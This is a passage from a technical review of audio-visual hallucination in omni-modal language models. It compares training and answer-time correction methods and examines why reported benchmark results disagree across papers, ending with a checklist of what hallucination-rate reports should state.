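|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 82.0% / 64.5% | 13.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2% | 80.5% / 71.5% | 16.9 |
| DPO | 76.0% | 82.5% / 72.0% | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4% | 77.0% / 77.5% | 18.9 |
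| ACPO | 79.9% | 80.5% / 82.0% | 30.6 |

The swapped pairs are captions, so the improvement on yes/no questions can't come mainly from learning AVHBench's templates. Some of the gain in caption scores may be in style, because CIDEr counts matching phrases and ACPO trains the model to write captions that mention only sounds. Even so, the trained model described a woman speaking and a cat meowing over a video of frogs, while the other models reported croaking.

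Training can also overcorrect. A model trained on only the second type of pair became worse than the untrained model at rejecting false claims about what was visible. Baid and colleagues avoided this by combining both types.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* uses swaps in both directions and needs no rejected captions. Its method, DMC-Repair, takes two clips with different answers to the same question, such as "Is there a cello sound?", and makes all four combinations of their images and sounds. For a question about sound, the soundtrack determines the label. Each image appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the image alone can't predict the answer. A mismatch between image and sound can't predict it either, because each answer appears with one matched and one mismatched pair.

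The same four combinations provide a measure of reliance on the image. If *E*ₐ is the average change in the logit gap when the sound changes, and *E*ᵥ the average change when the image does, the Shortcut Index is

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{|E_V|}{|E_A|+|E_V|}$$

When a question is about sound, the image's share of influence on the model's answer should be zero. Before DMC-Repair, the share was 0.56 for the model, which is based on Qwen2.5-Omni, so the image had slightly more influence than the soundtrack. Training on 6,176 combinations from music videos lowered the share to 0.22 on questions kept out of training. After training, the model's answers also followed the sound 13.7 points more often when the two inputs disagreed.

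On AVHBench, which was not used in training, accuracy on questions about sound rose from 61.9% to 67.7%. The gain came from questions about audible objects, where accuracy rose from 49.1% to 61.7%. Accuracy at rejecting sounds that were not there, calculated from these figures, stayed at about 74%, so the model missed fewer real sounds but hallucinated about as often as before.

### Reinforcement learning

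Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers to practice questions. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Fixed rules score a group of answers for format and correctness, and GRPO compares each score with the others in the group (*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, 2026).

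Like ordinary DPO, a reward for correctness doesn't check which input the model used, so a model that identifies a playing cello from the picture rather than the sound gets full marks. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* tested six reward schemes, four of which used another model to judge the answer's description of the input. None removed the reliance on the image. With rewards for format and correctness alone, the image's influence grew about twice as much as the soundtrack's.

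The order of training mattered. When GRPO followed DMC-Repair, the Shortcut Index stayed low, and accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound rose further, to 73.2%. Again, the gain came mostly from recognizing more real sounds. The model rejected false ones slightly less often, about 71% of the time.

Two other methods build the use of sound or video into the training objective. *OmniVideo-R1* (2026) encourages the model to be more confident with both inputs than with one. That suits questions that need both, but seeing a silent dog shouldn't make a model more confident in an answer about barking. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) instead weights each word of a reasoning chain according to how much it depends on the source modality, such as the audio, whereas GRPO normally weights all words equally.

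### Training compared with correction at answer time

In the supplement to *MoD-DPO*, training with MoD-DPO++ raises average accuracy on AVHBench from 72.1% to 80.4%, while AVCD, which is applied at answer time, raises it to 75.6%. However, AVCD is one of the weaker answer-time methods. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* compiles gains on questions about sound, and these show no clear advantage for training. The answer-time method MAD gains 5.7 points, MoD-DPO++ gains 6.0, and other preference-training methods gain 2.6 to 9.9, though the starting scores differ.

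Gains from training tend to shrink on a different test. MoD-DPO++ raised accuracy by an average of five points on AVHBench's two hallucination tasks, but by only 2.7 on CMM. This may be partly because its training questions use AVHBench's templates, and partly because half of CMM has no conflict between sound and picture to resolve. DMC-Repair provides the best evidence of transfer. After training only on music videos, its model followed the soundtrack 18 points more often in conflicts involving everyday sounds. All these tests mainly measure recognition of sounds and objects, so they provide little evidence about binding errors.

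Retraining mostly preserved general ability. Chen and colleagues report average gains of 2.4% and 3.6% for their two models on MMAU and MMMU, tests of audio and image understanding. DMC-Repair changed accuracy on IntentBench, a general omni-modal test, by less than a point. ACPO made captions of the picture slightly worse, lowering their METEOR score from 22.7 to 20.4 on ordinary clips.

Training can also take little compute for anyone who has the weights and the data. ACPO took about three hours on one GPU, and MoD-DPO++ took 1.8 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. These times don't include making the training pairs.

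## Comparing results from different papers

Two papers disagree on whether AVCD, the correction method that uses attention to identify the dominant modality, improves Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on AVHBench. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, which introduced CaRe, reports that AVCD raised accuracy from 69.8% to 79.2%. Sun and colleagues, who introduced PACD, report that it lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 71.3%. Both teams used the same 3,426 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the disagreement.

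### One model in three papers

Chung and colleagues, who introduced MAD, tested the same model with the same two methods. Their published totals aren't directly comparable with the others because they weight the two AVHBench tasks equally and include language dominance in CMM. The table shows their totals recalculated to match the other two papers, with AVHBench weighted by number of questions and CMM limited to visual and audio dominance.

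| Source | AVHBench: unmodified | AVCD | MAD | CMM: unmodified | AVCD | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRe paper | 69.8% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 72.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | 75.5% | 71.3% | 80.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 80.3% |
| Chung and colleagues | 75.6% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

On AVHBench, the three papers report almost the same score with MAD but different scores without it, so the gain from MAD is 11.2 points in the CaRe paper and about 5 in the other two. On CMM, the scores without MAD are close but the scores with it differ, and the gain is 2.0 points in the CaRe paper and about 12 in the others.

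### Tracing the differences

The unmodified score of 69.8% on AVHBench is the easiest to investigate because the main results in the CaRe paper don't match its figures for questions where the joint and single-modality runs disagreed. CaRe can change only those answers. For questions about sound, it raised accuracy on them by 17.3 points, from 45.8% to 63.1%. To produce the 13.3-point gain in the main results, the runs would have had to disagree on 77% of the questions. Even if all the other answers were right, the original accuracy would then have been at most about 58%, but the main results give 67.6%. Either the figures for the disagreements are wrong, or the 67.6% doesn't come from the run that CaRe corrected.

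The second explanation seems more likely, because the CaRe paper's accuracy and F1 for the unmodified model match those in the earlier OmniDPO paper on both tasks, to within rounding. But two teams with identical set-ups could get identical scores, and the CaRe paper doesn't say that it took the figures from elsewhere. CaRe's gain on AVHBench would be 6.8 points instead of 12.5 if it were measured from Sun and colleagues' starting score of 75.5%, which is about the same as PACD's gain of 6.5.

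Sun and colleagues' 71.3% with Qwen is the odd result for AVCD. Their 78.7% for AVCD on VideoLLaMA2-AV is within half a point of Chung and colleagues' 79.0%, so they could evidently run the method. AVCD's developers had tested it on VideoLLaMA2, but using it with Qwen means connecting its masks to a different architecture, and the teams may have done this differently. Sun and colleagues don't report F1 or the "yes" rate, which would help show whether AVCD missed more sounds or accepted more false ones.

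MAD's low score on CMM in the CaRe paper is harder to explain. Uninformative relevance scores could explain it, but they don't fit the paper's AVHBench result for MAD. When Sun and colleagues set all three relevance scores to one third, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 71.5% on CMM, close to the CaRe paper's 72.5%, but 77.6% on AVHBench, well below the CaRe paper's 81.0%.

The papers leave out many of the settings that could settle these questions:

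| Setting | CaRe paper | Sun and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames | Not stated | 2 per second, at most 768 | Not stated |
| Wording of the answer instruction | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Temperature | 0 | Not stated | 0 |
| Strength of MAD | Not stated | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| How the unmodified answer is read | Next-token logits, at least for CaRe's own runs | Generated text | Not stated |

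Papers can also use the same name for different procedures. Sun and colleagues and Chung and colleagues both test a simplified MAD called "Argmax". Chung and colleagues' version computes only the contrast for the most relevant modality, while Sun and colleagues' version still combines the runs but sets one relevance score to 1 and the others to 0. With VideoLLaMA2-AV, Chung and colleagues' version scores 80.5% on CMM's audio-dominance questions, and Sun and colleagues' version scores 71.3%.

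### What the prompt and the parser can do

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, measured how much such settings matter. Their system, OmniEvaluator, runs existing evaluation tools through a single interface. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the yes/no questions from POPE, the image test described in the first section. With the evaluation tool lmms-eval, the model scored 88.4% when prompted for a single word or phrase and 0.0% when prompted only for "an appropriate format".

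The model still recognized objects, but it had started to answer in full sentences, such as "Yes, there is a snowboard in the image", and the tool counted only one-word answers as correct. With a different tool, VLMEvalKit, a similar prompt change lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to judge whether an answer is correct, however it is phrased. It rated 88.4% of the first set of lmms-eval answers correct and 87.1% of the second, so almost the whole drop came from the parser. On MMStar, another image test, the prompt seems to have changed the answers themselves, because the score fell from 62.7% to 47.9% with lmms-eval and from 61.5% to 48.0% with the judge model. The judge model was right on only 85% of a set of answers that people had checked, so differences of a point or two in its scores mean little.

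These were image tests, and nobody has published the same measurements for AVHBench or CMM. But the POPE result shows that changing the parser alone can change a score by far more than any correction method improves it.

OmniEvaluator saves a record of each run so that others can repeat the run. The record contains the prompt template, generation settings, model revision, benchmark version, scoring settings, raw replies, processed answers and final scores. For video, it also contains the number of frames and how the system chose them. The CaRe, PACD and MAD papers don't give enough detail to fill in such a record, although the public code for PACD and MAD may supply some of what is missing.

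### How much of a lead could be chance

A score also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. If a model would get a share *p* of all similar questions right, its score on *n* independent questions will usually (95% of the time) fall within this margin of *p*:

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±4.5 points for the 400 questions in one CMM category, ±3.2 for both dominance categories together, and ±1.5 for AVHBench's 3,426 questions.

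Sampling error doesn't explain why the papers disagree, because they used the same questions. It matters for claims that one method is better than another in general. On AVHBench, CaRe leads MAD by 1.3 points, 82.3% to 81.0%. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be ±1.8 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

They answered the same questions, though, so much of the luck cancels out. If the test happens to contain many faint sounds, both methods lose points. The right check is therefore a paired test, which uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. If CaRe alone was right on *b* questions and MAD alone on *c*, McNemar's test calculates

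$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A *z* above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. CaRe leads by about 44 questions. A split of 122 to 78 would give a *z* of 3.1, so the lead would probably be real, but a split of 322 to 278 would give only 1.8, so the lead might be due to chance. The CaRe paper gives only the totals, which fit either split.

Sun and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to check PACD's gain. They drew 5,000 random samples of clips with replacement, each as large as the original test, and calculated the gain on each sample. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on CMM, the gain was 18.9 points, and the middle 95% of the samples ran from 15.9 to 22.0. The width of that range implies that PACD corrected about 168 of the 800 answers and made about 17 correct ones wrong. Sun and colleagues compared PACD only with the unmodified model, so there is no range for its 1.2-point lead over MAD with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B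 on AVHBench.

### Several questions about one clip

Sun and colleagues drew whole clips because answers about the same clip tend to be right or wrong together. If a soundtrack is muffled, a model may get every question about it wrong. AVHBench's 3,426 questions come from 1,287 groups, with about 2.7 questions about the same media in each. In the extreme case where a model gets either all or none of each group right, the test contains only 1,287 independent results, and the margin at 70% accuracy grows from ±1.5 to ±2.5 points.

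The effect is visible in Sun and colleagues' results for OmniVinci on SVHalluc, which has 2,405 questions in 872 groups. PACD raises accuracy by 12.8 points, with a range of about ±3.8. If the questions were independent, the range would be at most about ±3.7, even if PACD had changed as many answers as the two accuracies allow, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A test that treats the questions as independent would therefore overstate how certain the gain is.

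Sun and colleagues treated CMM's 800 questions as independent, although they come in pairs about the same clip. This could make the range too wide instead of too narrow. For example, a model that always says "yes" gets exactly one question in each pair right, so its score has no sampling error.

### Relative and absolute gains

The PACD abstract reports an improvement of up to 27.6%. This figure is relative to the starting score. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 68.4% to 87.3% on CMM, a gain of 18.9 percentage points. The same change is also a 60% reduction in errors, since the share of wrong answers fell from 31.6% to 12.7%. All three figures are correct, but the 27.6% can't be compared directly with another paper's gain of 15.4 points, because one is a relative change and the other is a difference in percentage points.

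Relative gains also look larger when the starting score is low, and they depend on the choice of baseline. Sun and colleagues report an average relative gain of 7.7% over the best baseline on two general tests, OmniVideoBench and FutureOmni. They used MAD as that baseline, but MAD scored lower than the unmodified model in three of the four comparisons. The average gain is 5.1%, or 1.7 points, when each comparison uses the better of MAD and the unmodified model.

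### Choosing settings on the test questions

A method with adjustable settings can look better than it is if its developers choose the settings using the same questions they report results on. The effect is probably small for MAD, which Chung and colleagues tuned on 100 examples from each benchmark. Even if the chosen strength setting scored five points too high on those 100 examples, this would add only about 0.15 points to the score on all of AVHBench. PACD was tuned on about 10% of each benchmark, so the same five-point error would add about half a point.

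The CaRe paper reports results for a range of confidence thresholds on all 800 CMM questions. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, the score varied from about 85.4% to 86.9%, and the main results use the best threshold. Tuning the threshold could therefore account for up to 1.5 points of CaRe's 9.6-point lead over MAD. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the main results use a threshold that scored slightly below the best.

The bigger problem is that a method's settings may suit only the benchmark they were chosen for. CaRe uses a different threshold and steering strength for MiniCPM-o on AVHBench than on CMM. Someone who wants to use it on their own videos would need labelled examples to find out which settings to choose. Comparisons are also uneven if a team tunes its own method on each benchmark but runs the older methods with their published settings.

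### Tests made of hard examples

Rong and colleagues built OmniHalluBench from the 60% of their candidate examples that were hardest for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a reasonable way to make a test that distinguishes between good models.

But leaving out easy examples can exaggerate what a correction achieves. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate examples, and a model correctly answers 95% of the 400 easy ones and 60% of the 600 hard ones. A correction fixes a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. On the hard examples, it fixes 60 answers and spoils 18, a gain of 7 points. On the easy ones, it fixes 5 and spoils 19, a loss of 3.5 points. The gain on all 1,000 is 2.8 points.

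A test like this also can't settle a disagreement about the full benchmark. Rong and colleagues found that MAD raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's F1 on CMM questions by 2.7. This doesn't confirm the CaRe paper's small gain, because the selection of questions, the measure and possibly the prompts were different.

### What a report of a hallucination rate should state

- What counts as a hallucination, whether omissions count, and what the rate is a share of (false claims offered, claims accepted or all answers).
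- The benchmark's version and subset, the number of questions and clips, and how anyone selected or filtered them.
- Perception accuracy and hallucination resistance separately for each task, with original and swapped soundtracks kept apart.
- The exact model revision, the full prompt, the temperature, and the number and choice of video frames.
- How the tester read the answers, how many replies were unusable, and how the score treats them.
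- What replaced any input that the tester removed.
- The settings of every method in the comparison, including the older ones, and which questions the developers used to choose them.
- A score for the unmodified model from the same set-up, or a clear statement that it comes from another paper.
- The gain in percentage points, with the number of answers corrected and the number spoiled.
- A 95% range that takes account of several questions sharing a clip, and a paired comparison with the best competing method as well as with the unmodified model.
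- The answer to every question, so that others can score the results differently or run their own paired test.
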